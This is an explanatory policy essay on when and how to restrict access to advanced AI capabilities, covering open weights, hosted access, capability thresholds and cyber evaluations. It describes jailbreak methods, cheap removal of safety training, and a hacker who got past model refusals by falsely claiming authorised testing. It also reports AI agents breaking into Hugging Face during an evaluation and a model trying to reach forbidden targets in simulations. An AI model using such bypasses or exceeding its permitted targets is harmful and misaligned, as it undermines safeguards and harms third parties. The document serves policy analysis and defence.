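# When to restrict access to advanced AI capabilities: criteria, proportionality and cooperation among allies

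## What does it mean to restrict access to an AI capability?

Restricting access to an AI capability means allowing only some people to use it, or allowing it only for some purposes. The capability might be breaking into a bank's computers or helping with laboratory work on a dangerous virus. The restriction might be an export licence requirement, a company's refusal to publish a model's files, a filter on the model's answers or an identity check. AI companies have restricted access since at least 2019, mostly on their own authority. In 2026 the United States government began to take part in deciding who gets access, and a topic in research ethics became an issue between allied governments.

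*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) separates two decisions that people often confuse: how capable a system may become, and who may obtain a given capability and on what terms. Restricting access is the second kind of decision. A government restricts access when it lets a company train a model but bars foreign customers from obtaining it. Forbidding the company to train the model at all would be a decision of the first kind.

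### Models, weights and hosting

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because more capable ones have appeared.

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine what output it produces from a given input. Developers arrive at the weights through training, which adjusts them repeatedly on examples. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Access is hard to control largely because copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison.

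A developer can offer hosted access, keeping the weights on its own computers while customers send requests over the internet through a chat window or an interface that other software can call. Or it can publish the weights as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. A company that hosts its model can watch how people use it, cap requests, close accounts, repair weak safeguards, investigate abuse or retire the model. Toh and Jain point out that the developer loses all these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded.

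Open weights have benefits that anyone arguing for restriction has to weigh. Researchers can study the model's internals, a clinic can use the model while keeping patient records on its own machines, and speakers of a language that big companies neglect can adapt the model to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open models distribute power and reduce single points of failure. It also says the best open models are only several months behind the leading closed ones, so when a developer withholds its weights, others will often soon publish a similar model.

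### Safeguards, jailbreaks and dual use

Developers try to make models safe to offer widely by adding safeguards. Some are built into the model, as when the developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data or trains the model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside it, such as filters that screen inputs and outputs, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. Companies increasingly combine several safeguards, expecting that a request that gets past one will face another.

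A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Bengio and colleagues describe some simple ones, in which users put a request in Morse code, translated it into a language that was rare in the training data, or broke a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over separate conversations. Many current models resist these tricks, but people keep finding new ones, and one crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Jailbreaks also range from narrow ones that work for a few requests to universal ones that work for most, so learning only that someone has jailbroken a model is little help in judging the danger.

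When a model's weights are open, users don't need a jailbreak because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Other researchers removed protections from a hosted model by using the service that lets customers train it further on their own examples. In that case, the host can at least notice the retraining and stop it.

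Blocking harmful requests is difficult because the same ability is often both useful and harmful, which is what dual use means. Software security is a clear example. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The maintainers used the finding to fix the flaw, but an attacker who found it first could have used it to crash firewalls.

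In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explains why sharing only part of an AI system seldom works. The same knowledge has both good and bad applications, and no amount of it enables only the good ones. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot called DialoGPT but, worried about offensive output, withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not get replies from the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the complete system.

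### Five points at which access can be cut

A person's access to a frontier AI capability depends on a chain of things that somebody controls, and a restriction can break the chain at any of five points.

Chips are the point of control furthest from the user. Frontier models need large numbers of advanced processors, and governments control their sale through export licences. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), in the Chicago Policy Review, notes that the United States shares this leverage with countries that hold other parts of the supply chain, such as the Netherlands with ASML's chip-printing machines and Taiwan with TSMC's factories. A government can lift a chip control at any time, but it cannot easily recover chips it has already let out. Chip controls also affect harmless uses, because a shortage of chips limits computing for medical research as well as for hacking.

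The developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. It can withhold them and publish later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person will find a copy elsewhere. Weights can also get out without the developer's consent. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of outright theft, but they doubted that AI data centres could hold off the best-resourced attackers.

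If the weights stay private, the provider can open or close access to the whole hosted model, and a government with authority over the provider can make it do so. This is the easiest restriction to reverse, since the provider can simply switch the service back on. But closing access does not retrieve the answers customers have already collected, which they can use to train a new model to imitate the hosted one. Shevlane lists quotas on requests as one defence against this.

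A provider can also leave the model running and block a single function. Google's Cloud Vision service, in an example from the same work, could recognise only the faces of a particular set of celebrities, and Google limited which customers could use this function. OpenAI sorted uses of its GPT-3 language models into those it considered generally safe (pulling keywords out of a passage), those it banned (spam) and those it judged case by case (posts for social media). The provider can undo such a rule or filter by changing settings. If it instead leaves hazardous material out of the training data, restoring the ability takes more training. That is a drawback for legitimate users, but it makes the restriction harder to remove if the weights become public. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards,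 though it may also weaken useful abilities.

Finally, access can be restricted for individual users. Suppose a developer does not want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. It could strip medical text from the training data, which would hurt everyone with a medical question, or, as Shevlane suggests, it could vet customers and turn away those who plan to diagnose. Trusted access instead lifts a block for people who pass a check. Security professionals who qualify for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) get models with fewer of the filters that stop cybersecurity work. The provider decides who gets access, sometimes with a government's advice, and can grant or revoke it one account at a time, but users who lose access keep what they have already learned from the model.

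Access controls closest to the user are the most precise, but they also depend most on the other controls. For example, an identity check on a hosted model does very little if people can download an equally capable model.

### From staged release to government involvement

The first well-known attempt to hold back a language model was OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 the company published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million weights in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, nine months after the first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger models to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse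 on social media, and that it wanted time to study the smaller ones first. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four universities and research centres early access to the larger models under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both.

It is hard to say whether the delay achieved anything. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but hardly any sign of people acting on it. That is equally consistent with a successful precaution and an exaggerated danger. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they could not see what well-funded state groups were doing. Students elsewhere had rebuilt the model before the nine months ended, and one group published its version partly to show that it could be done. The OpenAI team wrote that obscurity was by then no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate the results.

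OpenAI took another route with GPT-3 in 2020, partly for commercial reasons. It kept the weights and offered hosted access to approved users, who needed further approval to build a product on the model. Shevlane called the general approach structured access, in which the developer lets people use a model without giving them the information they would need to copy or alter it. This requires both use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from removing the use controls or building a version without them. Laboratories that print DNA to order already worked in a similar way, by screening each order before they filled it. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, harmful or not, and OpenAI could not control them once people had downloaded them.

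An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to a few companies that also sell the product. Shevlane's first answer was that governments or independent bodies could set the rules instead. The second was that open release spreads power less than its defenders suppose, since people who download a model can use it freely but have no say over how others use it, and the biggest gains may go to those who already have money, data or legal authority. The first answer depended on institutions that hardly existed in 2022. The second is a fair reply to the idea that openness alone equalises power, but it gives no reason to trust any particular gatekeeper.

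Governments stepped in quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which provides for a voluntary arrangement under which the government helps choose the first users of the strongest cyber models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days, according to the Chicago Policy Review. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Anthropic divided its verification programme into three tiers.

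*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the companies' phased releases back to GPT-2. The new element, it finds, is the government's claim to see models before anyone else, on the basis of a classified threshold. The companies still have a role of their own, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes them as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders get the best tools.

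### What has to be asked, and in what order

Whether an identity check on a hosted model is adequate depends on which capability it protects and whom it should keep out. It may be enough against a novice looking for a ready-made way into somebody's network. A foreign intelligence service could get past it with a borrowed identity, or avoid it by using an open-weight model that is a few months old.

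Authorities first need to establish what the capability is and how much danger it adds to what people can already do with other tools. They then need to estimate how long a restriction could keep it from the particular people they are worried about. If the answer is a few months, the next question is who could make good use of that time and whether they would have access to the capability. Authorities can then compare restrictions, including whether blocking one function would be as effective as closing a whole model, and what would happen to ordinary users who lost access. Who should decide, under what rules, and whether partner countries can run compatible controls also depend on the earlier answers, because a filter on one function and a ban on foreign nationals require different authorities, different evidence and very different cooperation from allies.

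## Which capability is at issue, and how dangerous is it today?

"Advanced AI" is too broad a target for a restriction, because a frontier model is rarely ahead at everything. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most capable model so far. But *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the scores by the consultancy noze, places the model last among those compared on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects, and third on an index of coding agents. The model leads in offensive security, the work of breaking into computers. A rule aimed at "the most advanced model" could cover Astra or miss it, depending on the test, and if it did cover Astra, it would also take away the model's help with tax forms and chemistry homework.

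Even "hacking" is too broad a category for a restriction. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes tests by Booz Allen, an American consultancy. Every model scored near the maximum at finding a flaw that the testers had planted, whether it was American or Chinese, open or closed. When nine frontier models looked for a genuine, unseen flaw in a large software library, they all scored zero. (Booz Allen also wrote that Anthropic's models had spotted this flaw and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it, but did not reconcile this with the zero scores.) A restriction based on the ability to find planted flaws would cover models that anyone can download, while one based on the ability to find unseen flaws might cover a single model or none.

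A usable description of a capability names the task, the user's skill, the possible harm and the test conditions. For example, an authority might worry that a model with no safeguards and $200 of computing would let someone with a year's networking experience copy the files of a small company that has no security staff. The model may add little for a professional. An attack on a power grid would do far more harm, but a test on a small company's network would be weak evidence that the model could help with one. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that developers are moving towards this kind of description. Because a model's absolute limit is so hard to find, developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of it in a given time.

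### The same attacker, with and without the model

Marginal risk is the harm a capability adds beyond what people could already do with other tools and models. Analysts can estimate it for one attacker by subtracting the harm expected with the best alternative from the harm expected with the model. Expected harm is roughly the number of attacks the attacker can attempt, times the share that succeed, times the average damage from each success.

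Suppose a criminal gang can attempt 20 break-ins a month with free hacking software and succeeds in two. A new hosted model lets it attempt 200 and succeed in 20, with the same techniques and success rate. The new model adds 18 successful break-ins a month compared with the free software. If an open-weight model would already let the gang succeed in 15, however, withholding the new model could prevent at most five.

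Real attacks in late 2026 followed a similar pattern. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The NCSC mainly blamed ready-made hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. These tools let attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and gained no new kind of ability.

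Withholding the newest frontier models would not have stopped the attackers who used open models. Better account checks might have stopped some of those who bought resold access. But incident reports aren't enough to measure the full effect of restricting access, because nobody knows how many attacks the same groups would have mounted without AI.

The alternative also improves over time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An estimate of marginal risk made in the spring may therefore be wrong by the autumn. AISI also warned that this gap does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they don't, a frontier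 model will help attackers most against well-defended targets, where cheap tools and old techniques fail.

### A dangerous capability or a weak safeguard?

When people call a model dangerous, they may mean that it can do something harmful or that its safeguards are easy to get past. An attacker gains little from an ability that the model reliably refuses to use. If a safeguard is weak, the developer can repair it and leave access open. If the ability is so harmful that no available safeguard is good enough, the developer has to restrict access to it or withhold the model. Cutting off every customer over a jailbreak that a new filter could block would stop a lot of legitimate work for very little benefit, but blocking one jailbreak still leaves the ability available to anyone who finds another.

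OpenAI measures a model's hacking ability and its resistance to jailbreaks separately. Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is also harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, though, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company runs its main jailbreak tests on the model without the filters that protect the public product.

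AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025 and found all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). An authority therefore needs to know what a particular jailbreak unlocked, how reliably it worked, and whether the attacker could have got the same help from a model that refuses nothing.

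AI agents can also cause harm during a developer's own testing. During an OpenAI cyber evaluation in 2026, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI's production safeguards were off. OpenAI later simulated a similar situation, and Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Choosing customers more carefully would not have prevented this break-in. The remedies are isolated test environments, monitoring and better training.

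### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when ordinary precautions are no longer enough. Each threshold describes a level of ability, and the developer promises stronger safeguards before further developing or releasing a model that reaches that level. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework.

In the framework's 2025 version, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (those set up to resist attack), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

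A model reaches Critical if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if, told only the broad goal, it can invent new ways of attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

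A model rated High would mostly help attackers do more of what they already do, while one rated Critical would help them attack targets that are currently hard to break. The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported in November resembles the harm expected at the High level. A government that waited for a Critical model before preparing its hospitals and town halls would have been too late for those attacks.

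The definitions leave room for judgement. OpenAI does not put a number on "many", and systems can be hardened to very different degrees. The company also rates its own models. A Critical rating brings delays and extra safeguards, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to avoid one, which makes the rating somewhat more credible when the company gives it.

### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. It then released the model widely but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

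One piece of evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. They were all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze. During the test, it also found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

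OpenAI also ran assessments led by human experts. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack. When the browser opened a web file, the attack escaped the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer and ran commands. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from ordinary user rights to full control.

The perfect score is the weakest part of this evidence because it involved known flaws that the model may have memorised. The score on recent flaws is more informative, and there Astra still failed more often than it succeeded. The browser and operating-system attacks come closest to what the threshold describes. But one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and an assessment led by experts does not clearly show what a model can do without people.

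Irregular, an outside evaluator, also measured a large jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports its results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15%, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". On a separate test of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. These figures show that Astra is far ahead of Sol, which OpenAI had already rated High. They don't show whether Astra meets the first Critical condition, but meeting the second would be enough under OpenAI's rule.

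### The Zero Energy test

The best public evidence on the second condition came in December 2026. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself, planning many steps and recovering when one fails. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company and where the testers had deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a harder range with no deliberate way in.

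Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, including a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra.

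| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that setting those five hours against the five months of preparation, as some news coverage did, compares passing a test with building one. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on the same network.

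The models got into the network by forming hypotheses about it, running experiments, and making or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. If the true success rate were below about 78%, a streak that long would happen less than one time in 20. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed against 12 different companies.

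Thesis9 describes several further limits. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into it from outside. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A typical solve took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a lot of time to notice. AISI did not test whether the models could stay hidden, keep their access or do real damage.

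Other differences from a real company could have made the test easier or harder than a real attack. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. The models had less to search but also had no employee to trick with a fake email. Many real networks are easier to enter than this one. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

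In June, *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a case study by Britain's science ministry (DSIT) and cyber agency (NCSC), had already warned that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real use. After the December result, though, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that the progress of frontier models had changed their risks.

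As of December 2026, an Astra model without safeguards would probably greatly help an attacker who already has a foothold in a hardened but unmonitored network. GPT-5.6 Sol, available since July, failed at the same task, so the marginal risk looks substantial here, though it looks small for routine attacks on neglected systems. It is much less clear how much the model would help against a company with a good security team. AISI removed the safeguards for the test, so the result also does not show what a member of the public could do with the product OpenAI sells. AISI considers the result a lower bound on the models' abilities.

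### What a threshold on the model alone can miss

AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more computing or different instructions. A model's ability depends partly on such conditions, and a threshold that ignores them can give a false sense of safety. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three main ways for users to raise a model's ability after training.

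A model's test results depend on how much computing it uses on each task. Users can increase this by letting the model reason for longer or by running many attempts and combining them. With one such technique, a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Another open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, but Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that this estimate was for models limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI later found that a higher limit changes both how capable models look and how fast they seem to improve.

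Users can also extend what a model can do by surrounding it with software. Google's Big Sleep system gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it became the first such agent to discover a zero-day flaw. Such additions cost little compared with training a model, and once someone publishes the design, anyone can copy it. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own elaborate system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Adding a cheap piece of software was also enough to eliminate the differences between models in Booz Allen's ranking of dangerous models.

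The last way is to give the model something its developer never had, such as a secret list of undisclosed software flaws, data on unpublished pathogens or specialised military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using a thousand times more computing power in training would have. Few people have access to such assets, but many of them work for governments, and developers can't easily test for the effect.

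One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and most other famous examples used models at or near the frontier, so controlling the best models would still control the worst outcomes. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model matters, but reply that cheap improvements let more people reach dangerous levels of capability even if the highest level doesn't rise. This is a good reply for most criminal hacking, since criminals don't need the best attack in the world. It is weaker for the rare tasks that only the newest models can do.

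A threshold should specify the tools and the computing budget along with the model. A developer that clears a model after testing it at $50 per attempt has learned little about what an attacker could do with it for $5,000. The developer also needs to repeat the test after release, once users have found new ways to run the model or computing has become cheaper.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

OpenAI's levels are fixed, so a model that meets the Critical description today will still meet it in five years, however many better models exist by then. A threshold can also move with the frontier, for example by covering only the strongest few models at any time. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and by December GPT-5.6 Sol was the model that could not solve AISI's range. A rule for the strongest few models might no longer have covered it by then,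 but it is still High on OpenAI's fixed scale.

A fixed threshold is more clearly connected to harm. Developers can publish it, others can test against it, and a harmless model isn't restricted just because it is the newest. But the threshold becomes less useful once open-weight models exceed it. The tests also become outdated. AISI expected the Zero Energy test to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time they tried.

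A moving threshold follows marginal risk more closely than a fixed one if it compares a model with what attackers can already get, which is usually the best open-weight model plus the best tools around it. If the comparison were with the best model in existence, a company could escape restriction because a rival had a stronger model that attackers couldn't reach. A model can be ahead of open models without being dangerous, so an authority could use a fixed level to decide which models need a review, and the comparison with open models to decide whether restricting one would still achieve anything. Outsiders can't easily tell which approach the US government takes with covered frontier models, because its benchmark is classified.

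### Why biology is harder to judge

The evidence on biological misuse is weaker than the evidence on hacking, largely because testers can run a realistic cyberattack entirely on computers. They can have a model attack a simulated network by itself and record every command. Growing a virus, however, requires a person to obtain the materials, keep the cultures alive and carry out delicate steps by hand. Even a perfect explanation of those steps from a model may or may not be enough for that person to succeed.

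Scores on biology tests therefore need careful interpretation. According to MLex, AISI said in December 2025 that frontier models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology. This is good evidence that models can provide expert knowledge, but it doesn't show how much that knowledge would help a novice who had a laboratory, money and the intent to cause harm. To find out, researchers would have to give some novices a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they carried out real laboratory work. They could do this safely only with harmless organisms, which would leave some doubt about whether the results applied to dangerous ones. Investigators also lack a steady flow of biological attacks to learn from, whereas the NCSC has one for hacking.

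Specialised biological software further complicates the assessment, because a general model may be more dangerous when combined with a tool that designs proteins. In October 2026 AISI published tests of whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited published information. If agents can do this, keeping the original tool behind an identity check offers less protection than it seems to.

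An engineered pandemic could still kill millions of people, so even a slight increase in its probability might justify a restriction. The case for restriction then depends much more on the size of the possible harm than on a measured increase in anyone's ability to cause it. This is a reason to restrict help with specific tasks, such as making a known pathogen more transmissible, and to leave the rest of biology open.

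## How long can a restriction keep a capability from the people it is aimed at?

People who can't get a restricted model will eventually get something equally good elsewhere, and after that the restriction mostly affects those who follow the rules. Before restricting a model, an authority needs to estimate how long the restriction will keep the capability from the people it is aimed at, and how much defenders could get done in that time.

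### Why a given level of ability gets cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between targeting the frontier, which moves, and targeting a fixed level of capability. Training frontier models takes more computing power every year, so a government can track them by watching a few companies. Keeping people from a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to guide a novice through an attack on the US power grid, gets harder every year, because the cost of reproducing a level of performance falls steeply once one developer has reached it.

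Toner writes that what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. The delay may be shorter, since *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

The risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists depends mostly on whether they can get a model above a fixed level of capability. If a 2026 model can break into a power grid, the grid doesn't become safer when a better model comes out in 2027. Toner compares this with nuclear weapons, whose ingredients have stayed scarce. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking, inspectors would have started with a few enrichment plants and ended up watching everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little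 uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective as the necessary chips became common.

Toner responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose to keep dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards. She is open to all these measures but thinks preventing the models' spread indefinitely is the wrong goal. She would treat the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

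For cybersecurity, that could mean helping power and water companies rework their defences, building the best models into security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. Much of this requires no AI. She also wants to lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation can start sooner.

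Toner doesn't promise that this will work. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several threats might also arrive within a few years of each other. Her argument concerns misuse by people, so it doesn't show that adaptation would be enough against AI systems that escape human control.

### Routes around a gate

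A gate (any rule or mechanism that admits some users and keeps others out) delays an attacker only as long as that attacker's fastest way around it takes. Even if competitors need eight months to match a restricted model, the gate barely delays a criminal who can rent somebody else's account the same day.

The simplest way around a restriction is to use another company's model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and Epoch AI lists API access from 23 April. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has observed. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so it was not a full substitute for Mythos Preview, but one company's restriction can't keep a capability scarce if competitors sell something similar.

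An attacker can also buy access from a reseller, who opens accounts with a provider and passes customers' requests through them. The provider sees only the reseller's accounts. It can close them, but a reseller with a supply of false or stolen identities can open more. The restriction therefore delays an attacker only until they find a reseller, unless the provider checks identities thoroughly and watches for accounts that seem to be used by many people at once.

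Some attackers don't need a reseller, because they can lie about what they are doing. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little evident skill who broke into at least 14 companies using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, after telling the models he was doing an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he got what he wanted by toning down the request and repeating that he had permission. Legitimate testers send very similar requests, so a filter that checks only the request can't reliably distinguish them from criminals.

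Rival developers have a slower route called distillation, in which they send a strong model many questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. This costs less than working out how to solve the same problems from scratch, and they need access only while collecting the answers. The copy is usually incomplete because it learns only from the answers the strong model gave. If a filter blocks working exploits, the copy isn't trained on them, but it still learns general programming skill, which is a large part of hacking.

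A model that only a few hundred vetted users can reach provides far less material for distillation than a public one, so restricting a model could also slow its imitators, though it is hard to know by how much. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, offers a simpler explanation than distillation for how Z.ai keeps up: the company is very good at its work and has been developing this line of models for longer than almost anyone. If that is right, stopping distillation would set Z.ai back only a little.

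Stealing the weights would give an attacker the whole frontier model at once, but it takes far more skill than renting an account. An intelligence service that succeeded would probably keep the copy to itself, in which case the theft would defeat a restriction aimed at that government but not one aimed at criminals.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

A restriction on a hosted model can remain effective for at most roughly the time it takes for an equally capable open-weight model to be released. Once people can download that model, account checks on the hosted one achieve little.

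The most recent estimate for hacking is six to seven months. Epoch AI reported on 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber tests, scored as well as the best closed models had that much earlier.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis of general ability, from May, shows how such an estimate works. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they randomly redrew the benchmark results many times and recalculated both models' scores each time. They counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these draws. The average lag was four months under this lenient rule, and six months when they required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher.

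AISI compared individual models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but rated its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2.

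| Estimate | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |

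The testers used different methods and models, so the rise from July to October is not good evidence of a trend. AISI's own measurements moved in the opposite direction, and most of the open models it tested in 2025 were six to ten months behind.

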